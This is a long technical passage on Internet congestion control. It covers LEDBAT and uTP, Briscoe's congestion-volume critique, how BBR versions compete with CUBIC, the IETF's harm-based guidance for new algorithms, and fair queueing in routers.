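The rule that uTP uses to set its rate became an experimental IETF specification, RFC 6817, *Low Extra Delay Background Transport (LEDBAT)* (Shalunov, Hazel and colleagues, 2012). It describes a "scavenger" that uses whatever capacity other traffic leaves free. A queue normally grows before it overflows, so a LEDBAT sender can watch the delay and react to congestion before any packet is lost.

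The sender writes the time on each packet. The receiver subtracts that time from its own clock and returns the difference in the acknowledgement. The two clocks usually disagree, but the error is nearly constant and cancels out when the sender compares two measurements. The sender takes the lowest value from about the last ten minutes as the base delay, which is the delay with an empty queue, and treats anything above it as queueing delay. Because this measures delay in only one direction, queues on the return path don't affect the estimate.

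The sender then compares the queueing delay with a target:

off_target = (TARGET − queueing delay) / TARGET

For each acknowledgement, it changes its congestion window by

GAIN × off_target × bytes newly acknowledged × MSS / window,

where MSS is the segment size and GAIN is a constant of at most 1. Over one round trip the newly acknowledged bytes add up to about one window, so with a GAIN of 1 the window changes by about off_target packets per RTT.

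Suppose the target is 100 milliseconds, the path takes 30 milliseconds when empty, and the receiver's clock is five seconds ahead of the sender's.

| Measured delay | Queueing delay | off_target | Change in window per RTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,030 ms | 0 ms | 1 | +1 packet |
| 5,055 ms | 25 ms | 0.75 | +0.75 packets |
| 5,130 ms | 100 ms | 0 | none |
| 5,180 ms | 150 ms | −0.5 | −0.5 packets |
| 5,430 ms | 400 ms | −3 | −3 packets |

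RFC 6817 requires a target queuing delay of 100 milliseconds or less. The International Telecommunication Union considers a total one-way delay of up to 150 milliseconds acceptable for most phone calls, so the queuing delay has to stay well below that. A much lower target would make the sender react to random variations in delay and leave capacity unused.

LEDBAT yields to ordinary TCP because TCP lets the queue grow much longer. For example, a 1 Mbit/s line might have an RTT of 60 milliseconds when empty and a buffer that holds one second of traffic, or about 83 full packets. A standard TCP flow grows its window to about 88 packets before it loses one, then halves it to 44. Even then, about 39 packets are waiting in the buffer, adding about 470 milliseconds of delay. The delay therefore stays far above LEDBAT's target throughout the TCP transfer, and the LEDBAT flow shrinks to its minimum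 window of two packets. When the transfer ends, the queue drains and LEDBAT uses the free capacity.

Two rules limit the damage if the delay estimate is wrong. The window never grows faster than standard TCP's one packet per RTT, and the sender halves it after a loss. Even a sender that reads every delay as zero is therefore no more aggressive than standard TCP. Norberg's description of uTP originally specified a milder cut, to 0.78 of the window, but a 2012 revision changed it to one half. Under the throughput formula of Mathis and colleagues, the milder cut would have let uTP send at up to about 1.6 times standard TCP's rate wherever loss controlled the sending rate.

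### Where yielding fails

LEDBAT can yield only if the queue grows long enough to measure. If the buffer holds just 50 milliseconds of traffic, it overflows before the delay reaches the target, and LEDBAT behaves much like standard TCP. The same happens when a router uses active queue management to keep the queue short. Fair queueing also prevents yielding, since a competing TCP flow builds its own queue and LEDBAT measures no extra delay. Shalunov and colleagues accept these cases because a short or separate queue already protects calls and other delay-sensitive traffic, which is what they wanted LEDBAT to do.

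LEDBAT yields less to a phone call than to a download. A call sends too little data to lengthen the queue, so LEDBAT can't detect the call and may keep adding up to 100 milliseconds of delay to it.

LEDBAT flows can also share a link unfairly. Suppose one flow is holding the queue at 100 milliseconds on the path in the table when a second flow starts. The second flow never measures the path with an empty queue, so it takes 130 milliseconds as the base delay instead of 30, and aims to add another 100. As the real queue grows towards 200 milliseconds, the first flow backs off and may end up with almost no bandwidth, an effect called the latecomer's advantage. One short gap in the first flow's packets is enough for the second to measure the base delay correctly, and Shalunov and colleagues expected normal irregularities in traffic to usually provide one. They decided against making the first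 flow cut its rate more sharply, which would empty the queue but make the rate fluctuate.

Their evidence that the protocol worked well in practice was admittedly anecdotal. They cited two BitTorrent products that used the 100-millisecond target, and left the effects of the target and other settings on real networks for further study.

The Register's *BitTorrent net meltdown delayed* (2008) raised another problem, which was that some providers apparently gave UDP traffic priority over TCP. On such a path, uTP would measure a short delay and speed up even while TCP traffic was congested. *Security Analysis of the Micro Transport Protocol with a Misbehaving Receiver*, by Adamsky, Khayam and colleagues, points out that uTP, like TCP, depends on honest receivers.

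### Whose interest yielding served

A sender that uses LEDBAT takes less than a TCP-friendly share of bandwidth. No standard required BitTorrent to yield in this way. It did so partly because the queue was usually in the user's own modem, so someone uploading to strangers during a call benefited when the upload gave way to the call. The same user had little reason to care about a queue further into the network.

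BitTorrent Inc. gave this as its main reason. In *Testing µTP*, a 2009 blog post for users, the company denied designing uTP for Internet providers and said it had built the protocol to help consumers. Norberg also explains the motive entirely in terms of the user's own connection. The design fits this explanation, since the limit on LEDBAT's target delay comes from how much delay a phone call can tolerate.

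But the company also had reason to fear the providers. Its product manager, Simon Morris, told CDRinfo that uTP would resolve the main problem providers used to justify interfering with BitTorrent. He described customers calling their provider for help because uploads had made their connection unusable. According to TorrentFreak's *uTorrent 2.0 To Eliminate The Need For ISP Throttling*, providers' throttling had prompted the company to look for a solution. BitTorrent's release announcement, *µTorrent v2.0 stable release* (2010), suggested that providers might take a friendlier view and throttle less, and mentioned early anecdotal evidence that they were doing so.

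A less flattering explanation was that uTP helped BitTorrent avoid detection, because equipment that recognised BitTorrent over TCP did not necessarily recognise it over UDP. The Register's writer first called uTP merely an attempt to escape traffic shaping. He withdrew the charge within days, but noted that users on BitTorrent's own forum were celebrating exactly that. The company acknowledged the effect in *Changing the game with μTP* (2009), but doubted it would last and said the aim was to make traffic-shaping equipment unnecessary.

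The user's own interest explains why a file-sharing program would yield on a home line, but it does not explain the timing very well, because full modem buffers were a problem before Comcast's resets became public. It also does not explain why the company presented its work to providers and took it to the IETF. The threat of interference probably explains much of both. That threat also gave the company a reason to care about shared links inside a provider's network, where yielding mostly benefits the neighbours. LEDBAT cannot distinguish a queue on the home line from one inside the provider's network, so the rule that protected the user's own calls also made the program yield to other people's traffic.

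Linux Magazine's *uTorrent uTP Protocol Goes Open Source* reported that major providers were still detecting and throttling BitTorrent traffic, a disappointing result if BitTorrent Inc. had expected better treatment in return. Some users objected that their own program was now slowing them down. The company replied that nobody can drive at 80 miles an hour in a traffic jam. That is true of a blocked home line but less convincing on a shared link, where the capacity a user gives up may go to somebody else.

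Princeton CITP's *Comcast and BitTorrent* had warned that a better protocol would achieve little unless users switched to it. BitTorrent, Inc. did not have to persuade them one by one, because it owned µTorrent and could deliver uTP in an ordinary upgrade. µTorrent had more than 50 million users, according to TorrentFreak's *uTorrent Reaches Milestone With 2.0 Release*. Much as with Berkeley Unix, one developer's decision set the behaviour of many machines.

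TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Open Sources ‘Improved’ BitTorrent Protocol* reported in 2010 that other developers were initially sceptical of uTP, but support spread. The documentation for version 2.0.11 of libtorrent, a library for building BitTorrent programs, still covers it. libtorrent's *uTP* gives the original reason for the protocol, which is that users find their Internet connection "stops working" when BitTorrent fills the modem's buffer.

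Software updates suit LEDBAT for the same reason, because they rarely have to finish at a particular minute and can easily disrupt whoever is using the computer. WordDisk's *Low Extra Delay Background Transport*, an undated encyclopedia page, lists Apple's software updates and Microsoft's system for distributing software within organisations among LEDBAT's users. It also gives an estimate that LEDBAT once carried 13–20% of Internet traffic, but that figure probably reflects BitTorrent's peak and is a poor guide to LEDBAT's share today.

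### Briscoe's case against equal flows

Bob Briscoe, then chief researcher at the British telephone company BT, thought that the dispute over file sharing came from a mistaken idea of fairness. In TCP and most of the research on it, fairness is measured by comparing the rates of flows. *Flow Rate Fairness*, his 2007 paper subtitled "Dismantling a Religion", argued that this approach shares out the wrong thing among the wrong parties. In slides from the same year, he asked two questions that equal rates per flow don't answer: how many flows an application may fairly open, and how fast a brief flow should go compared with a long one.

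Time matters as much as the number of flows. Suppose two people share a 10 Mbit/s link. One uploads all day, and the other wants to download 2.25 gigabytes in the evening. With equal shares, the download takes an hour at 5 Mbit/s. If the uploader gives way completely, the download takes half an hour, and the uploader has the whole link for the rest of the hour. Yielding halves the other person's wait, and the uploader still sends about 106 gigabytes that day. Requiring equal rates at every moment would prevent this arrangement, but LEDBAT approximates it.

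Briscoe proposed that users should be accountable for the congestion they cause to others, added up over time. The measure, congestion volume, is the amount of data a user sends multiplied by the fraction that the network is dropping or marking at that moment. Someone who sends 100 gigabytes at night, when the network drops 0.01% of packets, has a congestion volume of 10 megabytes. Someone who sends 5 gigabytes at the busiest hour, when it drops 1%, has a congestion volume of 50 megabytes, five times as much from a twentieth of the data. Opening more connections would not reduce a user's congestion volume, because it is totaled across all of them.

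RFC 5290, which the IETF published in response, defended the existing approach for "simple best-effort traffic", the ordinary traffic that gets no special treatment or pricing. It argued that roughly equal rates per flow are an appropriate goal for this traffic, though not the only possible one. Rough equality is also practical because routers and senders can approach it without knowing who is behind each flow or keeping an account for each customer.

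Engineers raised other objections in the mailing-list thread *why fair sharing?*. Antonov (2007) agreed with much of Briscoe's criticism but not with basing fairness on costs, because providers want to maximise profit and will favour their most profitable customers. Sergey Gorinsky, quoted by Wroclawski (2007), pointed out that an application can pose as several flows, so enforcing equality between flows does not work. He thought fairness should concern the people behind the traffic, but that this would require a very different network. Briscoe was still objecting in the mailing-list thread *FQ & VPNs* (2021) that equal rates at each instant ignore how long a user occupies the link.

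### Making congestion visible to the provider

Congestion volume is hard to bill because a user's own provider cannot see most of it. The provider sees packets enter the network, but routers much further along may drop or mark them, and only the endpoints reliably detect when that happens.

Briscoe and colleagues designed re-ECN to close this gap. The sender repeats the receiver's reports in the headers of later packets, so if 1% of its packets met congestion, it flags about 1% of the next ones. The provider counts the flags against each customer's allowance and slows down anyone who exceeds it. Equipment near the receiver compares the flags with the congestion marks added along the path, and discards traffic from flows that flag too few packets. Congestion Exposure (ConEx), a later IETF project, extended the idea to lost packets as well as marked ones. The IETF published the ConEx specifications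 between 2012 and 2016, and those that defined protocol changes had only experimental status.

The design probably explains why neither scheme came into wide use. Senders had to add the flags, receivers had to report congestion more precisely than standard ECN required, and providers had to install equipment to count and check the flags. Providers gained little until many senders took part, and senders gained nothing by declaring their congestion until a provider rewarded them for it. Heavy users had good reason to stay out. The ECN nonce had failed for a similar reason.

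Providers also had substitutes that were easier to introduce. They already knew how much each customer sent, and could limit or slow the heaviest users at busy times without changing TCP. An analyst wrote to the FCC in 2008 that the system Comcast promised in place of the resets would divide capacity among users instead of among protocols. This approach accounts for a user's effect on others less precisely than congestion volume does, but Comcast could introduce it without waiting for anyone else.

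## BBR, a new algorithm that competes with the old ones

LEDBAT measures delay so that it can give way to TCP. BBR, a congestion control algorithm that Google published in 2016, also measures delay, but it does not give way. Google built it for ordinary traffic such as YouTube video. The name is short for "bottleneck bandwidth and round-trip propagation time", the two quantities it estimates. BBR replaces AIMD with a different rule, but it shares links with many flows that still use AIMD.

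### Google's case against loss as a signal

Reno and CUBIC (the default in Linux) speed up until a buffer overflows. On a line with a large buffer, this causes the delays that Gettys called bufferbloat. Duke and Fairhurst write in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, the IETF's current guide for designers, that neither algorithm addresses this problem and that a new one could do better.

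A loss-based sender also slows down unnecessarily when radio interference destroys a packet on an uncongested path. Under the throughput formula of Mathis and colleagues, even 1% loss of this kind keeps a standard flow far below the speed of an idle gigabit link.

Google designed an alternative, BBR, to measure how fast the path can carry data and send at that rate. A long download would then run at full speed without filling the queue, which would improve service for the user and everyone else on the line. Van Jacobson, whose 1988 code had made packet loss the standard signal of congestion, helped design BBR.

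Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, found that BBR kept delay low only when no loss-based flow shared its buffer. BBR's first version tended to fill the buffer even when every flow on the link used BBR.

### Two estimates and a cap

A BBR sender estimates the bottleneck bandwidth as the highest rate at which data has reached the receiver over roughly the last ten round trips. It estimates the path's RTT without queuing as the lowest RTT it has recently measured. Multiplying the two estimates gives the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data that fills the path without forming a queue. For a 100 Mbit/s path with a minimum RTT of 40 milliseconds, the BDP is 500 kilobytes, or about 333 full packets.

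A sender that never exceeded its bandwidth estimate would never discover spare capacity, so BBR repeats a cycle of eight steps, each as long as the minimum RTT. It sends at 5/4 of the estimate in one step, at 3/4 in the next to drain any queue it has just created, and at the estimate in the other six. With an estimate of 100 Mbit/s, it sends at 125, then 75, then 100. If the link had room for the extra packets, the acknowledgements show a higher delivery rate and BBR raises its estimate.

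BBR has to measure the minimum RTT separately, because the sender's own packets may be lengthening the queue. If ten seconds pass without a lower measurement, the first version of BBR cuts its data in transit to four packets for at least 200 milliseconds and measures again.

BBR also caps the data in transit at twice the estimated BDP, which is a megabyte in this example. Google added this cap as a safeguard for paths where acknowledgements arrive late or in batches. The first version of BBR did not react to packet loss.

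### Why a loss-based rival retreats

Suppose a BBR flow and a CUBIC flow each get 50 Mbit/s of a 100 Mbit/s link whose queue is full. In its fast step, the BBR flow sends at 62.5 Mbit/s, so 112.5 Mbit/s arrive at the link. The link can forward only 100, of which BBR gets about 55.6. BBR keeps the highest delivery rate it has measured, so 55.6 becomes its new estimate. Both flows also lose packets because the queue overflows. CUBIC responds by cutting its window by 30%, but BBR doesn't react to the loss. CUBIC then grows back until the queue fills again, and BBR's next fast step takes a little more of the link.

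In the 2019 paper *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues expected BBR to keep taking more of the link until it had all of it, unless the cap stopped it. They calculated where the cap stops it.

Take a deep buffer that holds q packets, on a link that carries c packets a second, and let p be the loss-based flows' share of both. BBR's bandwidth estimate is then (1 − p)c. When the BBR flow drains its own packets to measure the RTT, its rivals' pq packets stay in the queue. They take pq/c seconds to clear, and BBR mistakes this delay for the RTT of the empty path. (In a buffer this deep, the true RTT is small enough to leave out.) Twice the product of the two estimates gives a cap of

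2 × (1 − p)c × pq/c = 2p(1 − p)q.

BBR takes more of the link until its (1 − p)q packets in the queue reach this cap, which happens when p = 1/2, so it ends up with half the link. This result doesn't depend on the number of rivals, so sixteen CUBIC flows that fill half the buffer limit BBR no more than a single one would. To check the formula, Ware and colleagues raised the cap from twice to four times the BDP. BBR's share settled at 75%, as the formula predicts.

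The full model adds the true RTT, the number N of BBR flows and the size X of the buffer in BDPs. The cap then allows the BBR flows a combined share of

1/2 + 1/(2X) + 4N/q,

up to the whole link. BBR also loses some sending time every ten seconds, when it waits for the queue to drain, for another 200 milliseconds and for one more round trip. Here is what the model gives for one BBR flow on a 10 Mbit/s link with an RTT of 40 milliseconds.

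| Buffer size | Share allowed by the cap | Time lost to RTT tests | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 BDP | 100% | 3% | 97% |
| 2 BDP | 81% | 3% | 78% |
| 4 BDP | 66% | 4% | 63% |
| 16 BDP | 54% | 9% | 49% |
| 32 BDP | 52% | 15% | 44% |
| 64 BDP | 51% | 28% | 37% |

The same BBR code starves a competing flow on some links and leaves it most of the capacity on others. Ware and colleagues cite measurements showing that home routers often have buffers of 10 to 30 BDPs, so many home connections probably fall towards the lower end of the table.

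### One flow against sixteen

Google's early presentations included a test of one BBR flow against one CUBIC flow in a deep buffer. In the version that Ware and colleagues reproduce in their slides, BBR got 40% and CUBIC got 60%, so BBR looked fair, or even more than fair, to CUBIC.

Ware and colleagues put one BBR flow against sixteen CUBIC flows on a 10 Mbit/s link with a buffer of 32 bandwidth-delay products. The BBR flow took about 40% of the bandwidth, when an equal share would have been 6%, and the CUBIC flows got less than 4% each. Later tests found that a single BBR flow took the same 40% when it competed with thousands of others.

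The model's median error was 5% when BBR competed with CUBIC and 8% when it competed with Reno. The model assumes long transfers with equal RTTs and a queue that is nearly always full. In very deep buffers, the shares took minutes to settle, which is longer than many real transfers last. The slow convergence also explains why earlier experiments disagreed, since short tests end before BBR reaches its final share against CUBIC.

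Sarpkaya and colleagues repeated the experiments on a different testbed, with newer software and buffers from 1 to 64 BDPs. They ran each 1,000-second transfer three times. The model's typical error was about 7% of the link's capacity, which is good for a formula that was six years old.

The model did less well in mixed groups. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, ran ten flows on a 100 Mbit/s link with a buffer of 1.5 BDPs and tried every combination of BBR and CUBIC. The BBR flows always got more than a proportional share of the bandwidth, especially when there were few of them. With one to five BBR flows, the shares never settled.

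Scherrer and colleagues trace the swings to the RTT test. If CUBIC has many packets in the queue during the test, BBR overestimates the RTT (by 34% in one example), which raises its cap. BBR then takes capacity from CUBIC for ten seconds. At the next test the queue is shorter, so the estimate and the cap fall and CUBIC recovers. An average over several minutes can look tolerable even though one side or the other is short of capacity for ten seconds at a time.

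### Would everyone switch?

A sender that competes with CUBIC flows on these terms has an obvious reason to adopt BBR. But if the BBR flows' combined share is nearly fixed, each flow gets less as more senders switch. With a buffer of 5 BDPs, the BBR flows in the model together get about 60% of the link, regardless of their number.

| BBR flows | Each BBR flow | Each CUBIC flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
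| 1 | 60% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 12% | 8% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 8.6% | 13.3% |

The first flow to switch gets six times its old share. At six BBR flows and four CUBIC flows, everyone is back to 10%, and nobody gains by changing. A CUBIC flow that switched would get 8.6%, and a BBR flow that switched back would get 8%. This is a Nash equilibrium, and Mishra, Tiu and Leong argued for such a mix in their 2022 paper *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant internet?*

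This is more encouraging than the TCP Game with SACK, in which a sender always gained by being more aggressive. But the result depends on the buffer size. At 1 BDP the BBR flows take all the bandwidth, so a sender would gain throughput by switching, however many others already had. The result also assumes that each flow is a separate player. A company that ran five of the ten flows and switched them together would raise their combined share only from 50% to 60%.

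### What versions 2 and 3 repaired

In March 2019 Google published *BBR v2* (Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides for the IETF that lists the faults of BBR's first version. Reno and CUBIC flows got low throughput when they shared a link with long BBR transfers. Packet loss was high where the buffer held less than 1.5 times the bandwidth-delay product. BBR also ignored ECN marks and was slow on paths that bundle packets, such as Wi-Fi.

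Version 2 responds to loss and to ECN marks. It adds a limit on data in transit that it lowers when packets are lost, and its RTT test cuts the data in transit to half a BDP instead of four packets. These changes made it gentler, probably too gentle to compete well with CUBIC. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that version 2 got less than an equal share against a single CUBIC flow, in both shallow and deep buffers. CUBIC keeps filling the queue, and the resulting losses keep version 2's limit low.

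Version 3, from 2023, keeps probing for bandwidth until the rate of packet loss or marking passes a threshold. Its results fell between those of the other two versions.

| Version | Against CUBIC, shallow buffer | Against CUBIC, deep buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than an equal share | less |
| 2 | less | less |
| 3 | about equal | less |

Versions 2 and 3 did better against Reno in deep buffers, because Reno is slower to take up free capacity.

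These tests used RTTs of 30 and 40 milliseconds. On longer paths, version 3 can still crowd out CUBIC. In *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 3,500 experiments with CUBIC against version 1 and another 3,500 against version 3. They report a large improvement from version 1 to version 3 overall, but none in some settings. In one experiment, a CUBIC flow shared a 200 Mbit/s link with two version 3 flows, with an RTT of 160 milliseconds and a buffer of 0.75 BDPs. CUBIC averaged 22.7 Mbit/s over the full three minutes, but got 4.2 Mbit/s once the rates had settled. An equal share would have been 67 Mbit/s.

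Sarpkaya and colleagues suggest that short and long paths differ because CUBIC needs much longer to rebuild its window after a loss when the RTT is high, and version 3 can take over the link in the meantime.

### Where BBR runs in 2026

By 2018 BBR was the default for YouTube, which then carried about 11% of Internet traffic in the United States. As of 2025 all Google sites use version 3, according to Ware and colleagues' 2026 paper. Google also plans to replace version 1 with version 3 in Linux.

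Many other companies use BBR. Sarpkaya and colleagues put its share at about 40% of Internet traffic by volume, citing *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census*, which Mishra, Sun and colleagues published in 2019. The figure therefore predates version 3 and is best treated as rough. A share of traffic also differs from a share of websites, because a few video services send much of the data.

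Companies that took BBR from the standard Linux kernel are probably still running version 1, which is more aggressive than the version Google uses. In Sarpkaya and colleagues' shallow-buffer tests, version 1 dominated version 3 much as it dominated CUBIC.

### Different rules for reading congestion

A sender can't tell how many flows it competes with. Three other flows at 10 Mbit/s each can produce the same pattern of acknowledgements as one flow at 30 Mbit/s, but an equal share of the link would be a quarter in the first case and half in the second.

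Flows that run the same algorithm get around this because they all use the same formula to convert the congestion they measure into a rate. *Contracts*, a 2026 paper by Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, calls such a formula a contract. A contract gives a flow's average rate as a decreasing function of some measure of congestion. Reno's contract is the formula of Mathis and colleagues, in which the rate is proportional to 1/√loss. The rate is proportional to 1/delay for Vegas, an older delay-based algorithm, and to 1/delay² for Swift, which runs in data centres. If two Vegas flows with equal RTTs measure the same delay but send at different rates, at least one is off its target and will adjust until their rates are equal.

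To find contracts by experiment, Agarwal and colleagues ran two to eight flows of each algorithm in a public collection on links of 24, 48 and 96 Mbit/s, then fitted curves to the results. CUBIC's rate was roughly inversely proportional to the loss rate raised to the power 0.65, and BBR's to the queueing delay raised to the power 0.89. Seven of the fifteen algorithms showed no consistent relation, and their flows shared bandwidth unequally even when all of them ran the same algorithm.

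Agarwal and colleagues analyze only flows that run the same algorithm and leave mixtures to future work, but a simple example illustrates what should happen when two flows with different contracts share a link. Suppose one flow sends at 100/d Mbit/s and the other at 1000/d² Mbit/s, where d is the queueing delay in milliseconds. At a delay of 10 milliseconds, both send at 10 Mbit/s.

| Link capacity | Queueing delay | Rate of the 1/d flow | Rate of the 1/d² flow |
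|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 Mbit/s | 20 ms | 5 | 2.5 |
| 20 Mbit/s | 10 ms | 10 | 10 |
| 60 Mbit/s | 5 ms | 20 | 40 |
| 300 Mbit/s | 2 ms | 50 | 250 |

Although each flow follows its own rule perfectly, the flows get equal shares on only one of the four links, and which one does better depends on the link's capacity. The rules of BBR and CUBIC differ even more, since BBR responds mainly to delay and CUBIC to loss. Buffer size determines how much delay builds up before a packet is lost, so it makes sense that their shares depend so heavily on it.

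Designers can't solve this by finding the best contract, because every contract involves trade-offs. A steep contract such as Swift's works over a wide range of speeds and needs little extra delay to accommodate more flows. But it magnifies measurement errors and gives much less bandwidth to flows that cross several bottlenecks. Over four equally congested links, a long-distance flow gets a quarter of what each local flow gets under Vegas, and a sixteenth under Swift. These trade-offs don't matter where routers use fair queueing.

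### Who has grounds to object

Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) argue in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* that equal shares are the wrong test for a new algorithm, because the test ignores which algorithm gets more. If two flows split a 100 Mbit/s link 90 to 10, Jain's index is 0.61 whichever flow gets the 90. But if the new algorithm gets the 10, only the person who chose it is worse off.

Ware and colleagues also consider equal shares impractical, since existing algorithms don't achieve them either. In a later talk, they pointed out that CUBIC, for example, can be unfair to Reno. Requiring new algorithms to be TCP-friendly instead would make them all copy Reno's limits, including its low speed on paths with a little packet loss.

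Ware and colleagues propose measuring harm instead, which is how much worse an existing flow performs once a new one arrives. For measures where more is better, such as throughput, harm is the loss divided by the original value. If a video call drops from 15 to 10 Mbit/s when a housemate starts a download, the harm is 0.33. For measures where less is better, such as latency, harm is the increase divided by the new value, so a rise from 40 to 50 milliseconds is a harm of 0.2. They suggest accepting a new algorithm if it harms flows of a widely used algorithm no more than those flows already harm each other.

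By this test, BBR's 40% share is acceptable against one CUBIC flow but not against sixteen. BBR takes 40% of the link from a lone CUBIC flow, a harm of 0.4. A second CUBIC flow would take half, a harm of 0.5, so BBR passes. When sixteen CUBIC flows share the link, each gets 6.25% of the capacity. A seventeenth CUBIC flow would cut each share to 5.9%, a harm of about 0.06. BBR cuts it to 3.75%, a harm of 0.4, which is nearly seven times as much.

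The test deliberately favours whatever is already in use, and Ware and colleagues leave open how common an algorithm must be to deserve protection. That question matters more as BBR spreads. They imagine a future Internet where most senders keep queues short and a company introduces something like CUBIC, which fills the buffers and spoils everyone's video calls. The test would then protect BBR's successors from the new algorithm.

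In *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness*, Zapletal and Kuipers (2023) doubt that unequal rates are a problem in themselves. They found that unequal rates did not slow users' transfers, and that slow start dominates short transfers. This is a reasonable defence of a 60–40 split, but it is harder to apply to a long transfer that gets 4 Mbit/s of a 200 Mbit/s link.

People whose connections are slowed by BBR rarely know they have grounds to object. Someone whose backup is slow because a video is playing in the next room will blame the provider or the Wi-Fi, and nothing on the screen shows which algorithm the video server runs. Complaints about BBR have therefore come mostly from researchers who could test it against competing algorithms.

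### What the IETF asks, and what it can't stop

Duke and Fairhurst's guide, published in 2025 as RFC 9743, replaced one from 2007. It adopts much of the argument from harm. The IETF has to consider whether a proposed algorithm could harm flows at the same bottleneck more than existing standard algorithms do, and harm includes added delay and loss as well as lost capacity. The proposal doesn't have to be strictly friendly to Reno or CUBIC.

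Designers must test their algorithm against the standard ones, with both short and long flows, and check whether it can starve other flows. It should avoid long queues and high loss, and under extreme congestion it should back off almost completely or stop. Designers should also examine what happens when senders or receivers cheat. According to the guide, the first version of BBR failed the packet loss criterion, and later versions fixed this.

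The guide sets no numerical thresholds for most of these criteria, so the IETF has to weigh each case. The guide also favors companies that can run large trials. An algorithm for general use without evidence from Internet-scale deployment can only become an experimental specification, which "SHOULD NOT" be switched on by default. One with a good record at that scale may skip the experimental stage and seek a place on the IETF's standards track. A company with traffic like Google's can collect that evidence on its own servers, while a university group would need to use someone else's.

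All of this applies only to people who want an RFC. CUBIC's designers described it in a research paper in 2008, and Linux made it the default. CUBIC carried a significant fraction of the Internet's connections before anyone submitted a draft to the IETF in 2015, and it became a proposed standard in 2023. BBR has followed a similar path. Duke and Fairhurst conclude from the two cases that deployment "is not, in fact, gated by the publication of the algorithm as an RFC".

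The IETF can still decline to endorse BBR version 3, which has to coexist better with CUBIC before it can become a standard, according to Ware and colleagues' 2026 paper. Google's sites were already using version 3 when it had not yet met that condition.

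## Routers that enforce shares

The IETF can't stop a company from deploying an aggressive algorithm, but the owner of a congested router can limit what that algorithm gains. Floyd and Fall (1998) argued in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* that routers had to do this, because the Internet was no longer a small community and nobody could count on every developer to include congestion control. Vendors didn't want to be blamed for damaging the Internet, but Floyd and Fall thought this social incentive was too weak to rely on. TCP users can't police each other because they don't know whom they are competing with, so any penalty for cheating has to come from the network.

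They illustrated the problem with the same mix of three TCP flows and one UDP flow as in Floyd's simulation of congestion collapse, but at first they left out the narrow line at the end. When the router sent packets in the order they arrived, the UDP flow took a larger share of the link the faster it sent, until it had almost shut out the TCP flows. Under round robin, in which the router serves each flow in turn, the UDP flow got about 25% of the link however fast it sent.

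Round robin did less well in simulations that added the narrow line to cause collapse from undelivered packets. With one UDP flow among the four, it kept the waste small. With three UDP flows and one TCP flow, useful traffic fell to 35% of normal, compared with 10% under first come, first served. The router gave the TCP flow its quarter of the link, but the other three quarters went to UDP packets, most of which were dropped at the next hop.

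Floyd and Fall also objected that round robin gives senders a reason to keep packets waiting at the router, because a flow misses its turn when its queue is empty.

### Tests for flows to restrict

They preferred to keep the single shared queue and restrict only the heavy flows that fail certain tests during congestion. Under RED, the flows that send the most packets also lose the most, so the router can identify heavy flows from its record of recent drops without counting every flow's packets.

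| Test | When the router restricts a heavy flow |
|---|---|
| Not TCP-friendly | The flow sends faster than the throughput formula allows at the current loss rate |
| Unresponsive | Loss more than quadruples, but the flow still sends at 90% or more of its old rate |
| Disproportionate | The flow's share of traffic exceeds ln(3n)/n, where n is the number of flows losing packets, and its rate is high for that level of loss |

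Under the throughput formula, a TCP flow should halve its rate when the loss rate quadruples, so the test for unresponsive flows leaves a wide margin. A flow's share of bandwidth counts as disproportionate above 34% with 10 flows and above 5.7% with 100. A flow can exceed this limit while following TCP exactly, for instance because its RTT is unusually short. Floyd and Fall therefore warned against restricting such flows too severely.

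The test for TCP-friendliness is weak in practice because it depends on a flow's RTT, which isn't available to the router. The router has to use the shortest possible RTT, twice the delay of its own outgoing link. With 1% loss and 1,500-byte packets, the limit is about 1.5 Mbit/s for a link with a 50-millisecond delay and 24 Mbit/s for one with a 3-millisecond delay. On the faster link, a flow whose actual RTT is much longer could take many times its proper share and still pass.

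Floyd and Fall did not propose a specific implementation. They thought having some mechanism of this kind in routers mattered more than exactly how it worked. One advantage was that each network could install such a mechanism without waiting for the others.

### Fair queueing

Nagle's *On Packet Switches with Infinite Storage* had earlier proposed a separate queue for each source, so that a source that sends too much lengthens only its own queue. But if the router takes one packet from each queue in turn, a source with 1,500-byte packets gets three times as much capacity as one with 500-byte packets.

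Demers, Keshav and Shenker corrected this in 1989 in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*. Their router calculates when each packet would finish if the router took one bit from each queue in turn, then sends whole packets in that order. In the example above, it sends three small packets for each large one.

This gives each flow an equal share, except that flows needing less get only what they need and the others divide the rest. Suppose three flows need 2, 4 and 10 units of capacity on a link that has 12. An equal split would be 4 each. The first flow needs only 2, which leaves 10 for the other two, or 5 each. The second needs only 4, so the third gets the remaining 6. Engineers call this max-min fairness, because no flow can get more without taking capacity from a flow that has the same amount or less.

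The table compares it with a shared queue that drops the same fraction of every flow's packets.

| Router | Third flow sends | First flow gets | Second flow gets | Third flow gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared queue | 10 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Shared queue | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 11.3 |
| Fair queueing | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Fair queueing | 100 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

With fair queueing, the third flow gains nothing by sending faster, and a BBR flow could not push a long CUBIC transfer below its share.

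Many home routers can run a version called FQ-CoDel, which is part of Linux. *Characterizing the Impact of Active Queue Management on Speed Test Measurements* (Ray, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested it on an open-source home router with the default settings. FQ-CoDel has 1,024 queues and lets each one send about one full packet per turn. It calculates which queue a flow goes in from the flow's addresses and port numbers, so two flows occasionally share a queue. With 50 active flows, each has about a 5% chance of sharing. If packets in a queue keep waiting longer than 5 milliseconds, the router starts dropping some of them. A large download therefore can't add seconds of delay to a phone call on the same line.

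Ray and colleagues report that deployment of active queue management is rising steadily, but they base this on conversations with US Internet equipment vendors, not on a count of deployments.

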